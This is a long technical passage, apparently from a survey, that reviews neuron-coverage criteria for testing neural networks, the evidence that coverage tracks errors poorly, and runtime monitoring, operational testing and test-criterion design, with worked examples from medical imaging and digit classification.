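Researchers responded with criteria that are harder to satisfy. Ma and colleagues published several in 2018 under the name DeepGauge. Most of them begin by recording the lowest and highest activation of each neuron on the training data, $\text{low}_n$ and $\text{high}_n$. For k-multisection coverage, the tester divides that range into $k$ equal sections, $S^n_1$ to $S^n_k$, and counts the sections that the tests reach. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, write it as

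$$\mathrm{KMNC}(T)=\frac{\sum_{n\in N}|\{m:\ a_n(x)\in S^n_m \text{ for some } x\in T\}|}{k\,|N|}.$$

Boundary coverage counts activations outside the range. If $U$ is the set of neurons that some test pushes above $\text{high}_n$, and $L$ the set that some test pushes below $\text{low}_n$, then

$$\mathrm{NBC}(T)=\frac{|U|+|L|}{2\,|N|}.$$

Strong neuron activation coverage, $|U|/|N|$, counts only neurons whose activations exceed the upper bound. Both measures rise when the tests differ from the training data, and some runtime monitors similarly use activations to flag unfamiliar inputs.

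Sun and colleagues adapted a stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage, which engineers use for high-integrity software. For a program that acts only if conditions A and B are both true, it requires tests in which changing A alone changes the outcome and tests in which changing B alone does. Three tests are enough: both true, only A true, only B true. In a network, a neuron in one layer plays the part of the condition and a neuron in the next layer plays the part of the decision. In the sign–sign version, the tests cover the pair formed by neuron $i$ in layer $l$ and neuron $j$ in layer $l+1$ if they include two inputs $x$ and $x'$ for which

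$$\begin{aligned}
\operatorname{sign} a_{l,i}(x) &\neq \operatorname{sign} a_{l,i}(x'),\\
\operatorname{sign} a_{l,h}(x) &= \operatorname{sign} a_{l,h}(x') \quad \text{for every } h\neq i,\\
\operatorname{sign} a_{l+1,j}(x) &\neq \operatorname{sign} a_{l+1,j}(x').
\end{aligned}$$

Three other versions replace one or both of the sign changes with a sufficiently large change in value. All four require a lot of computation, because two adjacent layers of 1,000 neurons each form a million neuron pairs, and 10,000 tests give about 50 million pairs of inputs to check them against.

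None of this necessarily helps with the two-neuron network. Suppose its training inputs ranged from −10 to 10, so each hidden neuron's activation ranged from 0 to 10, and suppose sign comparisons treat zero as "not positive".

| Criterion | Tests | Coverage | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 1, −1 | 100% | none |
| 10 sections per neuron | ±0.8, ±1.8, …, ±9.8 | 100% | none |
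| 20 sections per neuron | ±0.3, ±0.8, …, ±9.8 | 100% | at 5.3 and −5.3 |
| Boundary coverage | 11, −11 | 50%, the maximum | none |
| Strong neuron activation | 11, −11 | 100% | none |
| Sign–sign coverage | 0, 6, −6 | 100% | none |

Boundary coverage stops at 50 per cent because these neurons cannot output less than zero, so no test can push them below their training range. Twenty sections work where ten fail only because one of the twenty happens to run from 5 to 5.5, exactly where the errors are. A tester who did not know where the errors were would have no reason to prefer 20 sections to 10. Finding errors with sections is even harder in a real network, because an error may depend on the combined values of many neurons, and each section covers the values of only one.

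The score also depends heavily on these choices. Usman and colleagues measured the coverage that standard test sets achieve on several networks. LeNet-1 reads handwritten digits, ResNet20 sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, and TinyTaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway's centre line. For the last two rows, they used groups of neurons to keep the calculation manageable.

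| Criterion | LeNet-1 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% | 100% | 67.7% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 23.8% | 14.0% | 52.9% |
| 10 sections per neuron | 95.0% | 98.8% | 62.4% |
| 1,000 sections per neuron | 60.2% | 71.2% | 43.5% |
| Boundary coverage | 0.9% | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| Sign–sign coverage | 5.8% | 24.7% | 27.6% |
| Value–value coverage | 100% | 99.6% | 46.9% |

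Neuron coverage depends on the threshold, so the same photographs can cover all of ResNet20's neurons or only a seventh of them. The runway images appear to be the least thorough of the three test sets at a threshold of 0, but the most thorough at 0.75.

### Whether coverage follows errors

A coverage criterion could still be useful if tests with higher coverage tended to find more errors, whatever the reason. Early experiments seemed to show this. Researchers measured the coverage of an ordinary test set, added an equal number of adversarial examples and found that coverage rose.

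Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, pointed out that adding adversarial examples to a test set doubles the number of tests, and that more tests of any kind might raise coverage as much. They checked this with a ResNet-20 network and 1,000 sections per neuron. A set of 5,000 ordinary photographs covered 58.53 per cent of the sections. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised this to 63.83 per cent, while adding 5,000 more ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.50 per cent.

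In their main study, Chen and colleagues kept the number of tests fixed. They used nine pairs of data sets and networks, covering images, speech and steering, and built test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 inputs with a random proportion of adversarial examples. For each size and attack method, they made 500 sets and compared each set's coverage with its share of adversarial inputs and its share of inputs that the network got wrong. In general, the five neuron-based criteria did not have even a moderate positive correlation with either share. Strong neuron activation coverage did best of the five. Surprise coverage was more successful. It measures how widely the tests vary in their distance from the training data, as judged by the network's activations. One version had at least a moderate positive correlation in more than half of the nine cases, although its results were unstable and its settings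 were hard to choose.

A year earlier, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) had compared coverage with robustness across networks in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each with three methods and retrained it on the adversarial examples from each attack, which gave them 100 networks. For each network, they calculated eight coverage criteria and two measures of robustness, one of which estimates the smallest change to an input that would alter the answer. They found only limited correlation and concluded that improving coverage does not help to improve robustness. This is weaker evidence against coverage than the study by Chen and colleagues, because a coverage criterion is supposed to judge a set of tests, and a network can be fragile however thorough its tests are. But it does count against the idea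 that developers could make a network robust by retraining it until coverage rises.

Yang and colleagues tested that hope more directly. They repeated and extended an earlier experiment by Shenao Yan and colleagues, using four data sets and nine networks. They generated altered images, separated those that raised coverage from those that left it unchanged, and retrained networks on one group or the other. The two sets of retrained networks did not differ significantly in quality. They also confirmed that a tool guided by coverage finds fewer failures than gradient-based attacks, which use the network's weights to calculate how to change each pixel to make a wrong answer more likely.

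Trying to increase neuron coverage can even be counterproductive. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Harel-Canada and colleagues modified a gradient-based attack to also raise neuron coverage. The modified attack was worse at producing adversarial examples.

### A criterion without thresholds

In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed NeuraL Coverage, a criterion meant to meet many of these objections. It doesn't require choosing a threshold or a number of sections, and it accounts for how neurons vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, describe it as the leading criterion of its kind but argue that it isn't a coverage criterion.

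For a layer $l$ with $m_l$ neurons, the tester calculates the covariance of every pair of activations over the whole test set. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, the average squared distance from its mean. The score adds up the absolute values and then adds up the layers:

$$\mathrm{NLC}=\sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l}\left|\operatorname{cov}(a_{l,i},a_{l,j})\right|.$$

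Kim and colleagues object first that the score can fall when a tester adds tests. Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of 10 and −10, so that its variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers it to

$$\frac{100+100+25+25}{4}=62.5,$$

although the larger set contains everything the smaller one did. A programmer who adds a test never loses statement coverage, because the lines that earlier tests executed stay executed.

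Yuan and colleagues had noticed this and proposed skipping any test that would lower the score. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If 5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and adding 10 and −10 raises it to 62.5. If 10 and −10 come first, the score is 100, and 5 and −5 are skipped. Kim and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling standard test sets 20 times and comparing the highest and lowest scores. For small photographs, the lowest score was between 0.8 and 4.2 per cent below the highest, depending on the network. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, the gap was between 7.5 and 10.4 per cent. Shuffling alone could therefore reverse the ranking of two test sets whose true difference is a few per cent.

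The score also has no upper limit, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop. Adding up the layers weights them unevenly. In every case that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer contributed more than 89 per cent of the total.

Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which reflects the volume that the activations fill, but admit that this would not cure the main faults. The older criteria use thresholds and sections, which Yuan and colleagues wanted to avoid. These keep coverage from falling when tests are added and make it independent of the order of the tests, but they require arbitrary settings. Kim and colleagues leave open whether a continuous measure could have the same properties without arbitrary settings.

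### Language models

Nearly all of this work concerned image classifiers. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests seven criteria on transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. The models range from BERT, with 110 million parameters, to a version of LLaMA with seven billion, which is small by current standards. The paper defines a neuron's activation for a text as its average activation over all the tokens in that text.

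To separate the effect of errors from the effect of new inputs, they started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and added one of two sets of the same size, each made by slightly altering the original texts. In one set, the alterations left the model's answer unchanged, as when "How" became "Htow" in a task about whether two questions mean the same thing. In the other, the alterations made the answer wrong, as when "medicine" became "medicwne".

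Adding the wrongly classified texts raised coverage, sometimes by a lot. Across the decoder-only models, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 percentage points, but the harmless alterations raised it by 21.6 points. Ren and colleagues' headline figure for the increase due to the errors themselves, averaged over all criteria and types of model, is 0.32 percentage points. They give 0.28 elsewhere, and the changes they list for each criterion average about 0.23. The difference was statistically significant for most criteria, so coverage does seem to respond very slightly to errors, but far too little for a tester to infer from a rise in coverage that the new tests had found any.

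When Ren and colleagues added 5,000 misclassified texts to the tests for one model, T5, the NeuraL Coverage score fell from 0.188 to 0.154, as Kim and colleagues would have predicted.

### What coverage can still do

Kim and colleagues criticize NeuraL Coverage, but they also reject the idea that coverage should match the share of errors in a test set. A set containing only adversarial examples would reveal many errors but leave ordinary inputs untested, so a good criterion should give it a low score. On this view, Chen and colleagues judged coverage by the wrong standard. The objection is fair, but defenders of coverage still need other evidence that high coverage is useful. Kim and colleagues would look for it by deliberately planting faults in networks, or by checking whether a criterion helps a test generator find useful failures.

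Another defence of neuron coverage is that it measures the variety of a test set. Ren and colleagues compared a set of original texts with two repetitive sets, one the same size and one larger, both made by repeatedly altering a few of the originals. A criterion passed if it ranked the originals highest and the smaller repetitive set lowest. On classification tasks, criteria passed in 26 of 33 combinations of criterion, setting and model. Including translation and summarisation, the total was 44 of 55, or 40 of 45 without the two versions of NeuraL Coverage. Several failures came from low thresholds at which the tests had already covered nearly every neuron.

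They also checked whether coverage reflects class balance. A criterion passed if its coverage was highest for 2,500 texts from each of two classes, lower for 5,000 texts from one class, and lowest for 2,500 texts from one class. This held in 30 of 33 combinations, though 5,000 texts can easily score above 2,500 from the same class because most criteria tend to rise with any additional tests.

Yuan and colleagues used the same kind of ranking for images, and Kim and colleagues dispute it. Kim and colleagues compared the activations produced by different image sets and found that noisy copies of 100 random photographs resembled the full set of 10,000 quite closely, while copies of 100 similar photographs differed from it almost 200 times as much. Their comparison seems too lenient because it uses averages, and the average over 100 random photographs will be close to the average over 10,000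 even if every rare kind of photograph is missing. So the evidence that coverage tracks variety holds up reasonably well. But coverage helps only if the variety in the tests includes whatever makes the network fail, and the skin-cancer networks failed on an attribute that their developers' data hardly contained.

The remaining defence is that coverage can guide the generation of tests. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes the usual procedure. A tool takes an input from a queue, makes altered copies and runs the network on them. It keeps the copies that raise coverage as starting points for further alterations, and repeats this until it reaches a target or runs out of time. Fuzzers for conventional software work similarly. The assumption, according to Guo and colleagues, is that more coverage makes errors more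 likely to be found.

Ren and colleagues tested this with 1,000 starting texts and 10,000 altered ones. They replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses or repeated words, and counted how many of the altered texts the model got wrong.

| Guidance | Wrongly classified texts out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None (random alteration) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
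| All three combined | 2,045 |

The original criterion gained 15 texts, well within what chance would produce. All three criteria together raised the share of errors from 15.89 to 20.45 per cent, a gain of 4.56 percentage points, or 29 per cent more failures from the same number of altered texts. The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35 per cent, which its results do not support.

Random alteration would need about 12,900 texts to produce as many failures as the combined guidance does with 10,000. The guidance therefore saves time only if calculating coverage for 10,000 texts is faster than altering and running another 2,900. Ren and colleagues report that the combined guidance took about 265 seconds for classification and more than two hours for translation and summarisation, but they give no time for random alteration.

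Counting failures may also undervalue guided generation, because different methods find different failures. Yang and colleagues found that retraining a network on gradient-based adversarial examples did not repair the failures that a coverage-guided tool had found, and retraining on the tool's examples did not repair the gradient-based failures. This remained true when they limited the tool to small changes in pixel values, like those gradient-based attacks make. A developer who wants to find many kinds of failure therefore has some reason to use both methods.

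Coverage might also help when labels are expensive. Given 100,000 unlabelled photographs and money to label 1,000, a developer could pick the 1,000 that together cover the most neurons or sections. Ren and colleagues suggest this based on their results about variety, but they did not test it. The developer could not estimate the network's error rate in use from this set, because choosing photographs for coverage favours unusual ones.

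## How runtime verification takes its test cases from execution

Coverage criteria, random sampling and Wiesbrock's probability models all require testers to obtain inputs before release. Runtime verification removes this requirement because the monitor checks each input as it arrives.

### What a monitor judges

A test suite for a network consists of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with their correct outputs. Testers run the network on these inputs and draw a conclusion about inputs they did not test, such as that a property holds throughout the input space or that the error rate in use is below some limit.

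A monitor involves no such step from tested to untested inputs. When an input $x_t$ arrives at time $t$, the network computes its internal values $h(x_t)$ and its output $f(x_t)$. The instrumentation copies these, and the monitor applies a test criterion $C$:

$$v_t = C\big(x_t,\ h(x_t),\ f(x_t)\big) \in \{\text{acceptable},\ \text{alarm}\}.$$

The formula does not include the correct output, and the verdict $v_t$ applies only to $x_t$. Some criteria instead judge the last few inputs together. *Runtime Verification Based on Executable Models* (2013) also calls runtime verification passive testing, because the monitor only observes and does not construct inputs.

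Suppose a hospital uses a network to outline polyps in video from inside the bowel. Before release, developers test it on images they choose, in which doctors have outlined the polyps by hand. Runtime verification checks the network on the images the camera records from patients during use, and its verdict can arrive while the doctor still has time to look again. These images have no doctor's outline, so the check needs another criterion. Cheng and colleagues list four indirect ways to detect a perception network's errors: comparing its output with data from another sensor, checking it against domain knowledge such as the laws of motion, comparing successive outputs, or examining the network's internal values.

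A runtime monitor checks each input only when it arrives, so at release it has checked none. If the hospital buys a new camera next year, this year's verdicts will not cover its images.

### The argument for checking at runtime

The three premises about testing establish only that good test results are weak evidence in open settings. To recommend runtime verification, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues need four more:

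1. A system in use supplies its own inputs, so nobody has to assemble representative ones.
2. Surrogates that need no labels indicate how well the network is performing.
3. Monitors of these surrogates, placed wherever failures can enter the system, detect deviations as they arise.
4. A fallback can respond to an alarm soon enough to limit or prevent harm.

The premise about the supply of inputs is the strongest, because the inputs a network receives in use are the ones testers were trying to represent. They include images from scanners that did not exist at release. The premise holds even when a network changes its own future inputs, for example when a shop's recommendations affect what customers click on next.

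The evidence on surrogates is patchier. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues collected published monitors for images, text, audio, signals and tables, but for some problems, such as poor acoustics in audio, they found none they considered suitable. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) reviewed 94 studies of monitoring in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* and warn that some distribution shifts are harmless and some failures involve no detectable shift. In their example, a website uses a network to predict which customers will leave, and a monitor raises an alarm when page visits by younger users suddenly drop. The alarm looks the same for any of three causes. An advertising campaign may have temporarily brought in older shoppers, which is harmless. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the network needs retraining. Or a fault in the data pipeline may have corrupted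 the figures.

Monitoring every point where failures can enter would take a lot of resources, and Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues advise leaving out monitors for unlikely threats. Someone therefore still has to predict, before release, what might go wrong. If they miss a threat, no monitor will check for it, just as no test will include an obstacle missing from Wiesbrock's catalogue.

Whether a fallback can respond in time depends on the application. A doctor can usually repeat an examination, but a car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 14 metres in the half second that a monitor needs to confirm an error from five images, if the camera takes ten images a second.

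Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also argue that runtime verification should help with deep learning because it helps in aviation and other fields with complex systems. But the aviation monitors check explicit rules, so their success is not evidence that a surrogate will detect a network's mistakes.

### A test case without the expected output

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues write that in runtime verification, "test cases are extracted from the execution itself". This is a fair description of the server with the two-second deadline, because each request is an input and the deadline rule is enough to judge the response.

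A network's execution supplies only the input and what the network did with it, so "extracting test inputs" would be more accurate than "extracting test cases". Someone has to design the test criterion beforehand, which is the hardest part of the method. A test case taken from execution is therefore an input that the system received in use, paired with the criterion that the monitor applied to it. It is weaker than an ordinary test case because "acceptable" means only that the monitor detected nothing suspicious under that criterion.

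Other researchers distinguish testing from monitoring in different ways. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a report by a European research network, loosely defines testing as creating test cases and checking the resulting behaviour, and runtime verification as listening for events and checking the behaviour they reveal. On that definition, runtime verification has no test cases. According to Leest and colleagues, an earlier review classes monitoring as "online testing".

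The name is harmful only because it leads people to count accepted inputs as passed tests. If a network is wrong 1 per cent of the time and a monitor raises an alarm for 80 per cent of the wrong outputs, the monitor would label about 2,000 wrong outputs "acceptable" in a million inputs. Applying the rule of three to that log, as if every accepted input were a passed test, would therefore be a serious mistake.

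A test case taken from execution can become an ordinary test case if the correct answer is known later, for example when surgery confirms or refutes a diagnosis.

### Five steps for a heart-disease system

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues turn their argument into a five-step process and illustrate it with a system that helps clinicians diagnose heart disease. Its central model, LLaVA-Med, receives recordings of the heart's electrical activity (ECGs), ultrasound images of the heart (echocardiograms), patient records and a clinician's questions. It returns a diagnosis, a prognosis and, if necessary, a suggested treatment.

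The developers first define the system's requirements. They then identify its critical data paths, meaning the inputs, intermediate results and outputs where a threat to a requirement could arise. In the third step they choose a monitor for each threat on each path. For the heart-disease system, these steps lead to the following plan:

| Requirement | Data path | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses are correct about as often as a trained clinician's | All inputs | Detectors of unfamiliar data, invalid records and leading questions |
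| Small disturbances do not mislead the model | ECGs and echocardiograms | Detector of noise and deliberate alterations |
| The system explains which factors led to the diagnosis | Explanations | Measure of explanation quality |
| Risky treatments trigger an alert | Model outputs | Database of treatments and side effects |
| Patients' data stay private | Model outputs and explanations | Privacy filter |
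| Race, income and similar attributes do not affect the output | Model outputs | Fairness tests |
| Clinicians' corrections can safely update the model | Clinicians' diagnoses and all inputs | Detector of corrupted training data |

Some of these monitors resemble those for conventional software. For example, a monitor can use the database to reject a suggested drug that interacts badly with one the patient already takes. The monitors for the first requirement, which concerns how often diagnoses are correct across many patients, are much less direct. They check whether a single patient's data look familiar and valid and whether the question was leading.

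Suppose a patient's echocardiogram comes from a new type of scanner. The detector of unfamiliar data raises an alarm, and a clinician makes the diagnosis by hand. The system can add that diagnosis to its training data after checking it for signs of corruption. Another patient has a rare defect that is barely visible in an otherwise ordinary image. The model misses the defect, and the input monitors find nothing unusual. The treatment check also passes because the suggested drug is safe for this patient, so the clinician receives a wrong diagnosis without an alarm.

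The fourth step is to assess and tune the monitors, which again requires test cases. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to undermine the benefit of runtime verification, but they argue that monitors are easier to test than networks. A monitor's output has only two possible values, and developers can make test cases by altering existing data and checking whether the monitor flags the result as out-of-distribution. This tests whether the monitor recognises those alterations, but not whether it raises an alarm when the diagnosis is wrong. Developers also still have to guess which alterations resemble the shifts that will occur in the hospital.

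Finally, the developers deploy the system and log inputs and verdicts for every critical data path. They use the logs to investigate failures that the monitors missed and to recalibrate the monitors at set intervals.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues did not test the heart-disease system empirically. They infer from published results on the individual monitors that it would be significantly more robust and trustworthy than the same system without monitors. But monitors that work well separately can be a nuisance together. If seven monitors each raised a false alarm for 5 per cent of patients, independently of one another, the share of patients with at least one false alarm would be

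$$1 - 0.95^7 \approx 30\%.$$

Clinicians might soon ignore such frequent alarms. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues acknowledge that judging the system's value would require integration testing, ideally in a field study.

### Labelling a sample of live inputs

Operational testing also uses inputs from a system's real surroundings, but people label some of them. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) defines it for networks as testing a trained network on data from a specific context of use to determine its actual performance there. The paper contrasts this with debug testing, which aims to find as many errors as possible, however rarely they would occur in use. In its example, a hospital wants to adopt a network trained abroad to classify MRI scans. It can collect plenty of scans from its own patients, but labelling one may require a biopsy.

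If the hospital labels a simple random sample of $n$ scans and the network's true accuracy is $a$, the standard error of the measured accuracy is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. With a true accuracy of 90 per cent and 200 labelled scans, that is about 2 percentage points.

Li and colleagues tried to get the same precision from fewer labels. They divided the output range of each neuron in the last hidden layer into 20 sections, much as k-multisection coverage does. They then chose a sample that was spread over the sections in nearly the same proportions as all the collected inputs, rather than trying to reach every section. In 20 experiments with digits, road images and photographs, the method generally needed about half as many labels as random sampling.

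They also tried dividing the inputs by the network's confidence, meaning its highest class score. On digits, this cut the variance of the estimate to between 20 and 38 per cent of random sampling's when the network suited the data. When they swapped the labels of two digits in the training data, the variance rose to roughly three to four times that of random sampling. Confidence is therefore a poor guide when the network doesn't suit the data, which is the situation operational testing should reveal.

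The saving of half the labels did not hold up in general. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, compared eight sampling methods on 11 networks and found that six of them, including simple random sampling and the 2019 method, estimated accuracy about equally well overall. The methods differed more in how many errors they found. One of the six draws input $i$ with a probability $\pi_i$ that is higher when the network is less confident. To correct for this, it weights each error by the inverse of that probability. With $N$ collected inputs, $n$ draws, and $z_i = 1$ for an error and 0 otherwise, the estimated error rate is

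$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{z_i}{\pi_i}.$$

If an input was five times as likely to be sampled as it would be under random sampling, an error on it counts a fifth as much. With 200 labels on digits, this method uncovered about 70 errors and random sampling uncovered 15, which makes the method attractive to developers who also want examples of failures.

More recent work applies similar ideas to language models. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses a second model to select which inputs to label, and reports accurate estimates from few labels on four text-classification tasks. Longer answers are harder to handle, and *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) argues that a rival method suits generated text poorly because it turns every input into a true-or-false question.

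Automatic labelling makes operational testing almost continuous. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a production system that samples content every day and has a language model label it. The model is about 100 times as fast as human reviewers, which cuts labelling time from days or weeks to under a day. Its labels can be wrong, so someone has to check them against human judgement.

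A hospital could sensibly use both operational testing, which estimates how often a network is wrong, and a monitor, which checks the network's output for the current patient.

In shadow deployment, engineers run a new network on live inputs alongside the current one but keep its outputs from users. Engineers interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) described it as one of several possible stages before full release, along with trials on a small share of users. It supplies realistic inputs without exposing anyone to the new network's mistakes, but it provides no correct answers to compare the outputs with. Engineers can still look for disagreements between the two networks, as DeepXplore does. Shadow deployment is also less informative when outputs affect later inputs. For example, a new steering network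 receives only images from the path that the current network steers, so engineers cannot observe whether it would recover from its own errors.

### Returning failures to the test suite

Runtime results improve testing mainly when engineers add logged failures to the next test suite. Ten engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed reported doing something like this with their validation data. At one company, three people go through a queue of every failed prediction once a week. Analysts then collect more data similar to the failures and add it to the validation set for later versions.

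Taking test cases from execution partly answers the objection that testers cannot predict the conditions of use. After a new scanner has caused one wrong diagnosis, the hospital's developers can test every later version on images from that scanner. But this does not help the first patient, and the developers have to learn that the diagnosis was wrong. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that feedback on live predictions always took at least two weeks and sometimes never came. Another company hired freelancers to label about 20 live inputs a day.

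Logs soon become too large to add to a test suite in full. *Ever-Improving Test Suite by Leveraging Large Language Models* (Qiu, 2025) proposes a tool for ordinary software that prompts a language model with five yes-or-no questions about each logged input, such as whether it would execute more lines of code than the existing tests. The tool uses the answers to classify the input as already tested, not yet tested or error-prone. Its main version correctly classified 94 per cent of the already-tested inputs but only 24 per cent of the not-yet-tested ones. For a variant that also searched the project's code and tests, these figures were 41 and 61 per cent. The question about lines of code would not help with a neural network.

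*Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system for improving small language models in production. It pairs each set of failures with a regression set of inputs that the model had handled correctly, because old failures alone would not show whether a repair had broken something else. Each failure also needs a corrected output, which makes it an ordinary test case. Developers must keep some of the failures out of the training data. Neither set is a random sample, so neither gives the error rate in use.

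Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2023), in *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy*, simulated the whole loop of monitoring, labelling and retraining with handwritten digits. In each of eight cycles, the network received 1,000 unlabelled digits, and a monitor estimated the network's accuracy from the share of outputs that the monitor judged correct. If the estimate fell below 80 per cent, or more than 5 points below the accuracy measured before release, the system selected 500 digits for people to label. These went into the training and validation sets, and the network was retrained before the next cycle. From the fourth cycle, the experimenters swapped the labels 2 and 7 in the incoming data.

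The experiment ran the loop with two monitors. SelfChecker uses only the training data and the network's internal values, while DNN-OS also uses rules about the source of each digit. Users filled in three forms. One accepted only 1, 4 and 7, another accepted only 2 and 5, and the third accepted the remaining digits.

| Cycle | SelfChecker: estimated accuracy | SelfChecker: actual accuracy | DNN-OS: estimated accuracy | DNN-OS: actual accuracy |
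|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.9% | 86.0% | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| 4 (labels swapped) | 86.8% | 70.0% | 67.8% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 86.1% | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.6% |
| 6 | 86.6% | 70.7% | 72.5% | 78.1% |
| 7 | 86.4% | 69.5% | 85.0% | 88.8% |
| 8 | 86.7% | 69.2% | 85.1% | 89.4% |

With SelfChecker, the estimate hardly changed when the accuracy fell, so nobody labelled anything and the network never improved. With DNN-OS, three rounds of labelling and retraining brought the accuracy above its original level. But the experiment favoured DNN-OS, because the swapped digits, 2 and 7, belong to different forms. If the swapped digits had been 3 and 8, which share a form, the form rules could not have detected the change. The repair also required labels for half of the 3,000 digits that arrived in cycles 4 to 6, far more than most operators could label.

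A loop that depends on alarms can return only the failures the monitor detects. In the earlier example of a monitor that judges 1,100 outputs, reviewers who check all 180 alarms will find 80 of the 100 errors. The other 20 are among the 920 outputs without an alarm, so reviewers who label those at random will find about one failure per 46 labels. This takes a lot of labeling, but without it the test suite would omit the kinds of failure that the monitor cannot detect.

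*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives similar advice for systems in which a language model writes and runs software. It recommends starting with the 20 most recent failed runs, along with runs that appeared to succeed but whose results nobody verified. A reviewer reads each run from the initial request to the end and records the earliest failure that changed the outcome. If the log lacks the information needed to identify that failure, the engineers know what to log next.

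## Why test criteria are the main obstacle

In the experiment with swapped digit labels, the repair loop worked with one monitor's test criterion and failed with the other's. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues call designing such criteria the main obstacle to runtime verification, but they say little about why it is so hard.

### Four demands on a criterion

A test criterion for a network is usable at runtime only if it meets four demands:

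1. The monitor can compute it without the right answer.
2. Its verdict tracks the actual requirement, such as a correct diagnosis.
3. One execution, or a short window of them, is enough for a verdict.
4. It comes with a threshold that separates "acceptable" from "alarm".

The server's two-second rule meets all four criteria, because the rule is the requirement and contains its own threshold. Networks usually do jobs for which nobody can write such a rule. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they can't fully specify a system's operating conditions, whereas a network can learn from examples. The monitor's designer lacks that specification too. This would not matter for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, such as factorising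 a number into two primes, which anyone can check by multiplying them. No comparable shortcut is known for checking that a box drawn on a photograph surrounds a runway.

A second source of information sometimes meets the first demand. For instance, satellite navigation gives an aircraft's position independently of the camera. But Dario and colleagues note that for complex vision tasks there is no straightforward alternative to another deep network, and that rules about neuron values mean little to a safety engineer. Surrogates such as unfamiliarity are easy to compute and meet the first demand, but they fall short on the second.

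The third demand can't be met when the requirement concerns a rate. The heart-disease system had to be right about as often as a trained clinician, and one wrong diagnosis doesn't violate that requirement.

The threshold is hard to set because a score such as "distance from the training data" has no natural cut-off. Developers can pick the value that 1 per cent of their training images exceed. This roughly fixes how often the monitor raises an alarm on familiar inputs, but not the share of failures it misses, because the developers have no sample of future failures. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) compared monitors at whatever threshold gave each the best balance of missed events and false alarms. That is a reasonable way to compare monitors, but an operator can't choose a threshold this way without knowing which alarms are false.

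### Three things a criterion can test

A criterion can test whether conditions lie in the operational design domain, whether the input resembles the training data, or whether the network is likely to be wrong. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate these differences with a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training images may contain too few examples. A third sign may be represented in the training data but still be outside the model scope, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score and the network never learned that sign.

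Dario and colleagues sort monitors by the data they use. A design-domain monitor checks operating conditions against written rules, often using other sensors, and engineers can verify and certify it much like conventional software. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor compares the input with the training data and doesn't use the network. A model-scope monitor uses the network's internal values or outputs.

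This departs from common usage, since many published "OOD detectors" use internal values. Dario and colleagues reclassify these as model-scope monitors because an abnormal internal value alone doesn't show whether the input was unfamiliar or the network misread a familiar one. Hodge and colleagues, by contrast, use "OOD" for all three traffic signs.

Guérin and colleagues treat out-of-distribution (OOD) and model scope as two ways of grading a monitor, not two types of monitor. This seems the better way to judge whether a criterion is any good. A monitor that uses internal values may still be bad at finding errors, and only a comparison with correct answers can show how well it finds them.

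### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin and colleagues write the model scope of a network $f$ as

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the correct output. An input can be inside or outside the training distribution and inside or outside $D_f$, which gives four combinations. The table shows what a perfect OOD detector would do with each.

| | Network right | Network wrong |
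|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | accepts a correct output | misses an error |
| Out-of-distribution | raises a false alarm | catches an error |

A perfect detector would also have to resolve the ambiguity in "out-of-distribution". When Guérin and colleagues brightened a standard set of small photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 per cent. At the first step the images look different, but the network still gets four out of five right, so a detector that rejected them all would mostly reject correct outputs.

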